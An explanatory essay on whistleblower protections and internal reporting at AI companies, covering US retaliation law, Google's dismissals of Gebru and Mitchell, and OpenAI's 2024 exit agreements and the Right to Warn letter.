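# Whistleblowing and internal reporting in AI companies, and how good communication can reduce the need for it

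## What whistleblowing is and why AI work is a hard case for it

A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it. The legal meaning is wider than the everyday one, which tends to cover only people who go to the newspapers. For example, a staff notice at CSUDH, a California state university, includes anyone who reports a suspected violation to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate it.

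The case for protecting whistleblowers rests on what they know. According to *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets and pays for useful tips, has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012, according to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). These figures come from fields with detailed rules and auditors who know what to look for. AI has far fewer such rules and auditors, so outsiders depend more on insiders for information, and those insiders have less legal basis for their reports.

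### Where a concern can go

A worried employee usually starts with a manager, then goes to a compliance team or hotline, then the board, then a regulator or legislator, and finally the press.

A manager can do the most about a concern in the shortest time, by rerunning a test, delaying a launch, or explaining why the concern is mistaken. But the same manager also writes the employee's reviews. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, told his supervisor that two leaders of a trading desk were pressing him to slant his reports. According to Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the supervisor told him to write what the business wanted and eventually recommended removing him from his post, despite a recent strong review.

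A compliance team or hotline can investigate without going through the manager, often without knowing who made the report. Wallen Lawson, who looked after PPG's paint products in hardware stores, twice reported anonymously to the company's ethics hotline that his supervisor had ordered him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong shade so that the store would have to discount it. PPG investigated and eventually stopped the practice, but it left the supervisor in charge of Lawson, according to the California Supreme Court's ruling in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc* (Kruger, 2022). Lawson had also told the supervisor directly that he refused to take part, so his anonymity probably gave him little protection.

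The people who staff a company's internal hotline work for the company. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), from AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, cites a warning from the National Whistleblower Center that company lawyers must act in the company's interest and need not forward a complaint to the government. AIWI also cites research in which internal reporters made up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This figure shows that reporting internally does not guarantee protection from retaliation, but it does not show how likely retaliation is. If nearly everyone reports internally first, internal reporters will make up most of the cases however safe the internal route is.

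Unlike a compliance officer, the board can overrule the chief executive. But an employee who goes to the board has to go around every executive in between, and directors may well ask those same executives for the facts. Ganz and Koch recommend that the board govern the internal channel independently of management and the legal team, and ideally that staff be able to report directly to the board.

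Regulators can demand documents and bring cases, and legislators can hold hearings and change the law. American statutes give reports to them the strongest protection. Reporters still lose a good deal of trust at work if the report comes out. The report may also achieve little if nobody at the agency can follow the evidence, so Ganz and Koch want any agency that receives AI reports to have access to technical expertise.

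A journalist can publish a whistleblower's account but has no power to compel anyone. Publicity sometimes works anyway, though the whistleblower has almost no legal protection. International best practice is to protect public disclosure when the danger is grave or the wrongdoing persistently goes unaddressed, but Ganz and Koch leave such protection out of their recommendations for American bills because they find no US precedent for it.

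### At-will employment and the contracts around it

Most American employees work "at will", which means their employer may dismiss them at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid, or for no reason. Whistleblower statutes add to the forbidden reasons. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. Congress has instead passed separate laws for railways, food companies and other industries. Courts have filled part of this gap by barring dismissals that violate a clearly established public policy. This rule often protects employees who warn of a public danger, though even a lawyer may struggle to predict whether it will cover a particular warning. Gantt adds in *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* that a good claim for wrongful termination is a weak incentive to speak, because people want to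 know that they will keep their jobs.

At-will terms also weaken the promises in a company's own reporting policy. AIWI notes that standard disclaimers in employment contracts typically preserve management's full discretion, so a pledge not to retaliate may give an employee no enforceable rights beyond those already in statute.

Two kinds of contract restrict what workers may say. A confidentiality agreement forbids disclosing company information, such as an internal test result. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even when every fact in the criticism is public. An engineer who writes in a newspaper that the company's published safety rules are too weak breaks only the non-disparagement agreement, because the article discloses no confidential information.

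Companies have a serious argument for confidentiality. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about an advanced model, a rival could obtain the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by hiring someone with access to them, and published details of a dangerous capability could help people who want to use it. The public interest in banning criticism is harder to see. OpenAI's exit agreements, which until 2024 put departing staff's vested equity at stake, restricted both criticism and the disclosure of confidential information. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower, but workers can't count on that when deciding whether to speak, and the prospect of a lawsuit may be enough to keep them quiet.

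Trade-secret law applies regardless of what a contract says. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover reports of a danger that involves no suspected violation.

### How a worker proves retaliation

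When employers fire someone who has complained, they seldom give the complaint as the reason. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that the dismissal was unrelated to the issues she had raised. She denies the discrimination. An outsider cannot tell from the sequence of events who is right, and at first a court often cannot either.

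Courts have used two main tests for retaliation. Under the older one, named after the 1973 case *McDonnell Douglas*, the worker first shows a protected report, an adverse action and a causal link between them. The employer then offers a legitimate reason for the action, and the worker must prove that the reason is a pretext. Under the "contributing factor" test, the worker shows that the report was more likely than not one factor in the decision. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report.

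Lawson's case depended on which of the two tests applied. He had missed sales targets and failed to meet the goals of a performance plan, so PPG could cite a real reason for firing him. A federal trial court dismissed his retaliation claim because he could not show that the reason was false. In 2022, the California Supreme Court held that the contributing-factor test governs claims under the state's whistleblower statute. Kruger's opinion explains that the older test has courts look for a single true reason, so it works poorly when the employee underperformed and the employer also objected to the hotline calls.

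Even under the test that is more favorable to whistleblowers, one who wins at trial can lose on appeal. UBS dismissed Murray after his complaint, and he won at trial under Sarbanes-Oxley, the federal law on corporate fraud. An appeals court threw out the verdict because the jury had not been required to find retaliatory intent. In 2024 the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling, holding that a whistleblower does not have to prove such intent. The appeals court then threw out the verdict again because the trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. It held that the report must actually have helped cause the decision. Murray lost a $903,300 award and $1.77 million for legal bills, according to Claims Journal's *UBS Whistleblower Verdict Tossed Despite US Supreme Court Win* (2025).

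Murray argued that at least ten other federal appeals courts read the phrase broadly, and that the narrow reading stops workers from relying on timing and on what the employer knew, which is often all the evidence they have. The Supreme Court declined to hear his case a second time in November 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to revive UBS retaliation lawsuit* (2025). The narrow reading binds federal courts in New York and two neighbouring states. Kruger's opinion quotes the broad wording with approval, so a worker in California probably has a stronger case on this point.

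Ganz and Koch favour making retaliation easier to prove through a rule modelled on California's SB 497. The law would presume retaliation if an employer acted against a worker within 90 days of the worker's report. This would not have helped Murray, because UBS let him go five to six months after he complained.

### The existing American patchwork

Four statutes provide most of the legal protection relevant to whistleblowers at AI companies. The table follows the statutory texts in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5* and New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, along with the Supreme Court's reading of Dodd-Frank, the 2010 financial reform law.

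| Law | Whom it protects | What the report must concern | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley (2002) | Staff of companies with SEC-registered securities, and of their contractors | Certain federal frauds, including fraud on shareholders, or breaches of SEC rules | A federal agency, Congress, a supervisor or an internal investigator |
| Dodd-Frank (2010) | People who have reported to the SEC | Violations of securities law | The SEC, whoever else also hears of it |
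| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees, public and private | A violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation | A government agency, a person with authority over the employee, or a colleague who can investigate |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees and independent contractors | A violation of law, or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety | A supervisor, or a public body, normally after telling the employer |

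A worker has 180 days to file a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint with the Labor Department and two years to sue under the New York law. A worker who wins under Sarbanes-Oxley can be reinstated with back pay, and no contract can waive the law's protection or force the dispute into private arbitration. California's section forbids any "rule, regulation, or policy" that stops protected reports, but LawAI doubts that this wording covers an agreement with an individual employee.

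Paul Somers's case shows how much the choice of statute matters. He told senior management at Digital Realty Trust, a property company, that his supervisor had removed internal controls in breach of Sarbanes-Oxley. The company fired him, and he said it did so in retaliation. He did not file a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint within the 180 days allowed, and seven months after he was fired he sued under Dodd-Frank instead. Two lower courts sided with him, but in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 that Dodd-Frank does not protect someone who has reported only internally from retaliation.

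The Court relied mostly on the statute's text, as SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* explains. Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as a person who provides information to the SEC, and Somers had not done so. Somers and the federal government objected that auditors and lawyers often have to report internally first, and that two workers who suffered the same retaliation would be treated differently just because one had also written to the SEC. The Court answered that auditors and lawyers are protected if they report to the SEC before the retaliation begins, and that the difference in treatment fits a law meant to get people to tell the SEC. Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Limits Whistleblower Protections Under Dodd-Frank* points out that people who report internally at listed companies can still use Sarbanes-Oxley if they file in time.

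The ruling gives a well-advised employee a reason to contact the SEC early, perhaps before the company has had a chance to respond. New York's law, by contrast, requires the employee to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and allow a reasonable time for correction before going to a public body, unless the danger is imminent, the employee reasonably expects a cover-up, or the supervisor already knows and will not act.

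Some other laws do protect warnings of danger, including Illinois law and the federal law for government employees. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that Congress has extended a similar rule to staff of government contractors, which could matter as AI companies sell more to the government. However, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that protection is generally stronger in the public sector, while private companies build most of the large models.

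### Why AI fits these laws badly

AI work is a hard case for whistleblowing mainly because much of what AI workers fear is not illegal. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose own evaluation shows that a new model, with a little prompting, can plan cyberattacks that would cripple infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to evade, misdescribes the results in public and releases the model. A prosecutor might find a crime in this after a disaster. Before one, it is doubtful whether the company has broken the law and whether an employee who warns the government would be legally protected. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, narrows this gap in protection for some workers.

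The evidence is also technical, secret and known to few. Outsiders rarely understand a fast-changing system as well as the people who built it, and trade-secret and copyright law can keep them from examining it. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* suggests whistleblowing as a remedy for this opacity. Secrecy also makes it harder for a reporter to stay anonymous. If only four people saw a test result, a hotline that withholds names will not protect the reporter's identity for long.

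Experts also disagree about how dangerous the technology is. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* argues that this disagreement could make a "substantial and specific" danger hard to prove, and mentions a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Sayidali and colleagues think the existing phrase is adequate, since courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. Theirs is the stronger argument when the finding is concrete, such as a model that gives working instructions for a weapon, because a statute like New York's requires only a reasonable belief in the danger. But the phrase may not cover a forecast that the next generation of models will escape control. Bullock and Arnold expect highly speculative fears to fall outside even the leading federal bill, which uses the same phrase.

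High pay gives AI workers more to lose by speaking up. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median annual pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000, with 44–57% of it in equity, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year. Courts would probably let a wronged employee recover lost equity, but existing whistleblower statutes do not explicitly provide for it. Many AI workers also depend on an employer to sponsor their visa and, if fired, may have to leave the country before their case is over.

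Safety researchers face a further difficulty because finding problems is their job. In some states, an employer can argue that a researcher who reported a flaw was only doing her job, not whistleblowing. Statutes in California and New York rule out that argument.

### One engineer, several laws

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco works for a privately held AI developer with no registered securities. In its published safety framework (its rules for testing and restricting dangerous models), the company promises to run a biological-weapons test before every release. Two days before a launch, she can find no record of the test, though the launch document describes testing as complete. She suspects that someone skipped it, but another team could have run it under a different name.

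She tells her manager. Section 1102.5 protects her if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking a law. Breaking a company rule is not enough unless it also breaches SB 53. If the company repeats the claim of complete testing to customers or investors, she may have grounds to suspect fraud or false advertising, and then the section covers her even though checking tests is part of her job. Sarbanes-Oxley does not apply to her employer. Dodd-Frank would protect her only if she had reported to the SEC, and only over something like misleading investors. Because she has told only her manager, it does not protect her, just as it did not protect Somers.

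In New York, she would have firmer protection for the same conversation, because the law there requires only a reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger. The company could reply that a missing record is not a danger, and she would answer that the test exists because the company thought the danger worth checking for. With the launch two days away, she might also be able to go straight to a public body by arguing that the danger was imminent.

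If she sends the test logs to a newspaper, none of the four statutes protects her, and the company can sue her over the confidentiality agreement and the trade secrets. Section 1102.5 would not defeat the trade-secret claim, because it does not override genuine trade-secret protection, according to the law firm Work Lawyers. If she keeps the matter inside the company and it dismisses her five months later, citing slow work, she will need to show that her question about the test contributed to the decision, probably using emails that the company holds. If the other team did run the test, a manager can settle the matter the same afternoon by finding the log and showing it to her.

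## Google's dismissal of two AI ethics leads, 2020–2021

Between December 2020 and February 2021, Google lost both leaders of its Ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. The team of about twelve people studied the social harms of AI. Gebru was known for research showing that commercial face-analysis software worked far worse on Black women than on white men. Her dispute with Google began when managers told her to withdraw a research paper and would not give her their objections in writing. She was out of the company within two weeks. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned.

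### The paper

In September 2020 Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written about the ethics of large language models, which generate text by predicting likely words. They decided to write a survey of existing research, and Mitchell, three other Google researchers and one of Bender's students joined them. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argued that researchers were building ever larger models without weighing the drawbacks.

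"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cited an estimate that a single, unusually energy-intensive training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. It added that the people most exposed to climate change were the least likely to benefit from the models. It also warned that training text from the internet over-represents some groups and carries their prejudices into the model, and that the datasets had grown too large for anyone to document. Another concern was that readers take fluent text as meaningful, although a model only stitches words together by probability, like a parrot. The paper gave the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them".

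Google had a commercial stake in the subject because its language model, BERT, helped run its search engine. The draft mentioned BERT more than a dozen times. But Mitchell expected the paper to bore people, according to Simonite's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021). An academic who read the submitted draft called it "middle of the road".

### The order to withdraw it

Several senior people knew about the paper early. In October Gebru described the draft to Jeff Dean, the head of Google Research, who replied that he would learn from reading it. She also told the communications department and Marian Croak, an executive on an internal review panel, who asked for a copy. Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and it passed a day later, according to Vice. She and her co-authors then sent it to an academic conference.

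On 19 November Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google Research, called Gebru to a video meeting at a few hours' notice. Kacholia told her to withdraw the paper by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving, or remove the names of its Google authors. She then gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a list of objections and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it. Simonite's account of the list relies on Gebru's memory and the notes she took at the time. The list included no specific edits. The objections were that the paper treated its topics "casually" and was too bleak, and that Google had engineered its own uses of the technology to avoid the problems described.

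Gebru spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply that asked how she could revise the paper. In an interview with MIT Technology Review (2020), she said Kacholia responded the following Monday only by asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or taken the names off.

Dean gave the staff Google's reasons on 3 December, the day after Gebru's exit, in an email reproduced in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper only one day before the conference deadline, although Google requires two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for feedback. He added that reviewers then found that it ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. At a staff meeting in February, he also objected to the use of environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred", according to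 Dastin and Dave (2021), in *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*. Gebru defended the citation and said that many of Google's peer institutions had cited the paper.

An error of that size would be worth correcting, but authors normally do that by revising the paper. The charge that they ignored other work looks weaker. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), based on a copy of the draft, reports that it had 128 references and mentioned efforts to shrink models and measure their bias. Bender said she was open to adding more references. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review. The conference's own reviewers accepted the paper.

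Google had also begun to vet research more closely that year. Under a "sensitive topics" policy that staff dated to June 2020, researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain subjects, including bias in Google's services. In an investigation carried in Insurance Journal as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), Reuters found that Google had asked researchers on at least three papers not to show its technology in a negative light. A manager told one group to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The reporters could not determine whether Gebru's paper went through this process.

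### Resignation or firing

On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the first, she offered Kacholia to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave once she had made sure that her team could cope. Dean described this to staff in less conciliatory terms, saying that Gebru had demanded the identity of every person consulted and their exact feedback, and had said she would resign if she did not get them.

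Gebru sent the second email to an internal list for women and allies at Google Brain, the company's main AI lab. She described the order to retract the paper and accused Google of silencing marginalised people. She told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because, she said, leaders would face no consequences for ignoring them, and to consider "what types of pressures can also be applied from the outside". The belief that speaking up is useless is a common theme in research on employee silence, and here it led Gebru to recommend outside pressure.

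Kacholia rejected the conditions the next day and wrote that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects". She cited the message to the list as behaviour unfit for a Google manager. Gebru first heard the news from a member of her team, who wrote to ask whether she had resigned.

As Google says, Gebru was the first to raise the possibility of her leaving, but her offer was conditional and for a later date. Google made her departure immediate and gave her conduct as the reason for the hurry, so "firing" is the more accurate word.

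Very few people knew why Google wanted the paper withdrawn. Dean said he and Kacholia made the decision after consulting people they did not name. Bengio had the document, and Gebru had heard him read it. Simonite could not establish exactly who decided to stop the paper or why. Google told him that managers had held back partly because they feared Gebru would spread the feedback around the company. Her email to the list somewhat supports that fear, though she sent it only after they had refused to discuss the feedback with her.

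### Mitchell's dismissal

Mitchell, a co-author of the paper, told Google in an email that firing Gebru was a "really, really, really terrible decision", VentureBeat reported. She also wrote a script to search her corporate email. According to Simonite's sources inside Google, she was retrieving her own notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. In January 2021 the search set off a security system and Google locked her account. Google said she had downloaded many files and shared them with people outside the company, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021).

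Google fired Mitchell on 19 February. In a statement printed in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company said she had breached its code of conduct and security policies several times, including by removing "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". Mitchell wrote on Twitter that she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and to speak up about Gebru's firing.

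Both accounts could be true. Someone collecting evidence of discrimination will probably copy emails that name colleagues, and the employer can then describe the same emails as private data. Google did not identify the files in its statement, so an outsider cannot tell how serious the breach was. An outsider also cannot tell whether Google would have fired a less critical employee for it, the question a court applying the contributing-factor test would ask. The same difficulty arises with OpenAI's dismissals in 2026, which the company also justified by how the employees had handled information.

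### Protest, resignations and new rules

Within days of Gebru's departure, more than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest. By 15 December, MIT Technology Review reported over 2,600 employee signatures and 4,300 from outside supporters, and the employee count later reached nearly 2,700. The signatories called the episode "unprecedented research censorship" and retaliation. The remaining Ethical AI team wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking for an apology and Gebru's return. *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020) reports that they also wanted Kacholia removed from their reporting line.

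David Baker, an engineering director with 16 years at the company, quit over Gebru's treatment, and AI News (2021) reports that an engineer named Kannan also resigned. Bengio announced his departure in April. Both women had considered him an ally, but he said he was leaving for other opportunities (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021, *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group*), so his reasons are less certain than Baker's. The conference that accepted the paper dropped Google as a sponsor, and nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Pichai questioning his commitment to preventing harm from AI.

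Pichai had promised in December to review how Google handled Gebru's exit. The company's lawyers investigated with an outside firm and finished on 19 February, the day Google fired Mitchell. Google did not release the findings. Dean wrote to staff that the company should have handled the matter "with more sensitivity" and apologised for that. The Hill's *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher* noted that he did not apologise to Gebru directly.

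He also announced that human resources staff would review "sensitive" departures and that the group that works on retaining employees would more than double in size, according to KVIA. Google would tie the pay of vice presidents and those above them partly to diversity goals. It also began testing a questionnaire to assess the risk of each research project and guide researchers through the review of their papers. Executives promised to introduce the questionnaire by the end of June and said that most papers would need no extra vetting. Dean admitted that the "sensitive topics" review "is and was confusing" and asked a senior research director, Zoubin Ghahramani, to clarify the rules.

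These changes made review more predictable, but probably no less demanding for work like Gebru's. A Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers and product teams. The researcher Nicholas Carlini had already complained about lawyers' edits in an email to hundreds of colleagues that February. He said they had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks" in a paper on how language models leak their training data. Google denied trying to control the tone and said it had corrected legal terms that the researchers had used inaccurately.

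Google also put ten research teams, including Ethical AI, under Croak. Several members of the team learned of this from the press.

### What a reporting channel could have done

AIWI lists Gebru's case as whistleblowing that began internally and then became public, but the label fits loosely. The paper's warnings came from published research, and the dispute over it did not involve a concealed test result or a broken law. California's section 1102.5 would hardly have covered warnings about energy use and biased text, and employers can generally decide what their staff publish under the company's name. However, Gebru also complained of discrimination, and employment law forbids retaliation for such complaints.

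A misconduct hotline would therefore have had little to investigate in the order to withdraw the paper. Gebru also describes the feedback in her email as a confidential document to human resources, so a channel run by that department would not have been independent. An appeal against the review decision to someone outside Dean's division would have been more useful. That person could have read the objections, passed their substance to the authors without naming the reviewers, and decided whether the paper needed revision or withdrawal. Academic journals use a similar process, in which reviewers usually stay anonymous but authors see the reviews.

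An independent channel might have helped Mitchell more. If she could have asked it to preserve her notes and the related emails, she would have had less reason to copy them herself. But she would have had to trust it, and the two women's earlier experience gave them little reason for trust. Gebru and another colleague had warned Dean about a researcher previously accused of sexual harassment. After Google fired him over further accusations, his lawyers accused the two women of defamation, and Google's lawyers advised them to hire their own. Google has said it began investigating as soon as it received reports about the man.

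### Where an explanation might have changed the outcome

The easiest time for Google to act was early October. If the two-week rule mattered, a reviewer could have held the paper back before it went to the conference, and product managers could have raised their objections during revisions.

The next chance came between 19 and 30 November. Kacholia could have handed over the written objections, or answered the six-page reply. Dean's complaint about energy efficiency concerned one of the paper's eight sections, and a few citations and a corrected figure might have addressed it. Other Google researchers told Simonite that they could usually work through managers' objections to a paper.

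On 2 December Google could still have shared the feedback without naming the reviewers, or agreed a leaving date with Gebru and told her team itself. Even some colleagues who disapproved of her conduct thought the company handled her exit badly. Publishing the inquiry's main findings later might have eased suspicion among staff, depending on what those findings were.

It is uncertain whether any of this would have kept Gebru at Google. She and others believe that managers suppressed the paper because it criticised a technology with commercial potential. If they are right, a frank explanation would have confirmed her suspicions and perhaps only started the quarrel sooner. Some suspected a turf dispute with other teams working on responsible AI. Managers may also have wanted her gone for other reasons. She had clashed with them over diversity for two years, and one Google researcher called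 her behaviour "very far outside the norm".

Google and Gebru could still have settled their dispute over the paper. Kacholia had asked Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names, and Gebru had offered to remove her own name in exchange for an account of the review and a clearer process next time.

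## OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter, 2024

Gebru and Mitchell both criticised Google in public after they left, but few people who left OpenAI did the same before May 2024. When the two leaders of its long-term safety team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in the same week that month, Sutskever wrote that he was confident in the company and Leike at first wrote only "I resigned." Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, revealed a reason why former staff rarely criticised the company. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to do so, and those who refused risked losing equity that was probably worth millions of dollars.

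### How the agreement worked

OpenAI's employees often received most of their pay as equity units in a holding company. The units vested on a schedule, and staff assumed that they owned vested units outright. But the holding company's founding documents required former employees to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their vested units.

A release is normally a promise not to sue over past disputes, and companies often ask for one. The release that OpenAI sent to departing employees also contained a non-disparagement agreement with no end date and a confidentiality agreement that covered the release itself. A new hire could easily have failed to foresee these terms. In exchange for signing, employees received only the equity they had already earned.

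Vox obtained hundreds of pages of documents and found two cases in which the exit papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for two more weeks to review them, and OpenAI replied that not signing "could impact your equity". A lawyer who drafts such agreements told the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that people who receive equity should expect a non-disparagement clause, but that seven days was far too short and 21 would be more usual (*OpenAI Fallout*, 2024). Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that it was "egregious and unusual" to threaten equity that had already vested.

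Most people signed. When one person consulted a lawyer instead, OpenAI made a different threat, that he could not take part in future "tender offers" unless he signed. Because OpenAI was a private company, its staff could sell their units only at these occasional sales, which the company organised. He would have kept units worth a great deal on paper but been unable to sell them, and OpenAI could still have said truthfully that it had never cancelled anyone's equity.

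The agreement was hard to challenge because it was secret. Someone considering a job at OpenAI could not learn the terms from former staff, and someone leaving could not ask earlier leavers whether the company had ever carried out its threat. Outsiders could easily take former employees' silence for contentment. Only someone who had refused to sign was free to describe the agreement, and according to *OpenAI Fallout*, everyone had signed until Daniel Kokotajlo refused in the spring of 2024.

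### Kokotajlo's refusal and Altman's apology

Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, had first raised his concerns inside the company. In 2023 he told the chief executive, Sam Altman, that OpenAI should "pivot to safety" and spend more time and resources guarding against AI's risks. He later told The New York Times that Altman had claimed to agree but that little had changed. He resigned in April 2024.

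Zvi's *OpenAI #8* reproduces a statement in which Kokotajlo explained that he and his wife had decided his freedom to speak mattered more than the equity, worth nearly $2 million. He told OpenAI that he considered the policy unethical, and the company accepted his decision. He then confirmed publicly that he had given up the equity to leave without signing.

Piper's article appeared on 17 May. The next day Altman apologised, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. He invited former employees who were worried about their agreements to contact him, although they had promised not to mention those agreements. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

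On 22 May Vox published documents that made these explanations harder to accept. Kwon had signed a termination letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. In April 2023 Altman had signed the holding company's documents, which also let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses had got into the documents without Altman's knowledge.

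The signatures don't prove that Altman knew, because executives do sign long documents without reading every clause. But if he didn't know, he went about five years without learning of a condition that his staff routinely enforced. Some former employees did not believe him. Todor Markov, who had moved to the rival company Anthropic, wrote in a 2025 court declaration that Altman "had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of OpenAI's practices and about his part in them, according to Fortune (2025).

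### What the release left open

OpenAI reversed its position on 23 May, writing to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, and would not enforce the non-disparagement terms, NBC Los Angeles (2024) reported. Kokotajlo kept his equity after all. The company also promised to remove the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees. The main exception was for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

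Some former staff were unsure how firmly the message bound OpenAI. In many of the emails, the company wrote that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, and that intention could change. Beth Barnes, a former employee who later worked at the evaluator METR, noted that her agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, received an email releasing him from the ban on criticism but not from the promise to keep the ban secret. He asked whether he could say that he had been free to speak since the email arrived, and OpenAI agreed.

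The release seems to have reached nearly everyone it was meant for. Piper had spoken to about half a dozen former employees beforehand, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them. Apart from people with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email.

The threat over tender offers was harder to settle. OpenAI said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as everyone else and that it did not expect this to change. But CNBC found that in at least two tender offers, former employees could sell at most $2 million, compared with $10 million for current staff. One former employee asked whether OpenAI would ever exclude anyone from a sale and when he could expect a reply, but he had received neither answer when he spoke to CNBC. Another employee, who had just resigned, wrote on an internal channel that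 after hearing the leaders' responses, "my trust in them has been completely broken."

### Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of Sutskever and Leike's team, in April 2024, the same month that Kokotajlo resigned. Aschenbrenner gave his side in a podcast interview in June, which Zvi summarised. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop spies, particularly from China, from stealing its model weights and research secrets, and he sent it to the board after a major security incident. He said the human resources department then gave him an official warning for sharing it with the board and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

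By his account, OpenAI then went through his communications and questioned him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company. The main reason it gave for firing him was a leak. About six months earlier, he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers for comment, after removing what he considered confidential. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people across most tasks) by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner replied that his team's public mission already implied those dates. The company also accused him of not being forthcoming because he could not remember everyone who had received the document. He said he had been told that without the security memo he would have been warned rather than fired.

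In July 2024 an OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

The alleged remark about the memo would be strong evidence under the contributing-factor test, because a court would not have to infer a motive from timing. But only Aschenbrenner has described the conversation publicly. Even if his account is accurate, he might have struggled to bring a claim under California's section 1102.5, because a company can have poor security without breaking a law.

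Aschenbrenner was about to receive equity worth close to $1 million when OpenAI fired him. The company offered to let him have it if he signed the exit papers, but he refused. His colleagues could reasonably have concluded that taking a concern to the board was dangerous.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former AI workers published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They argued that companies know far more about the risks of their models than they are required to disclose, and that ordinary whistleblower laws do not cover many of these risks. Eleven signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*.

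Seven people gave their names:

- Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI
- Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind
- Neel Nanda, then at Google DeepMind and previously at Anthropic

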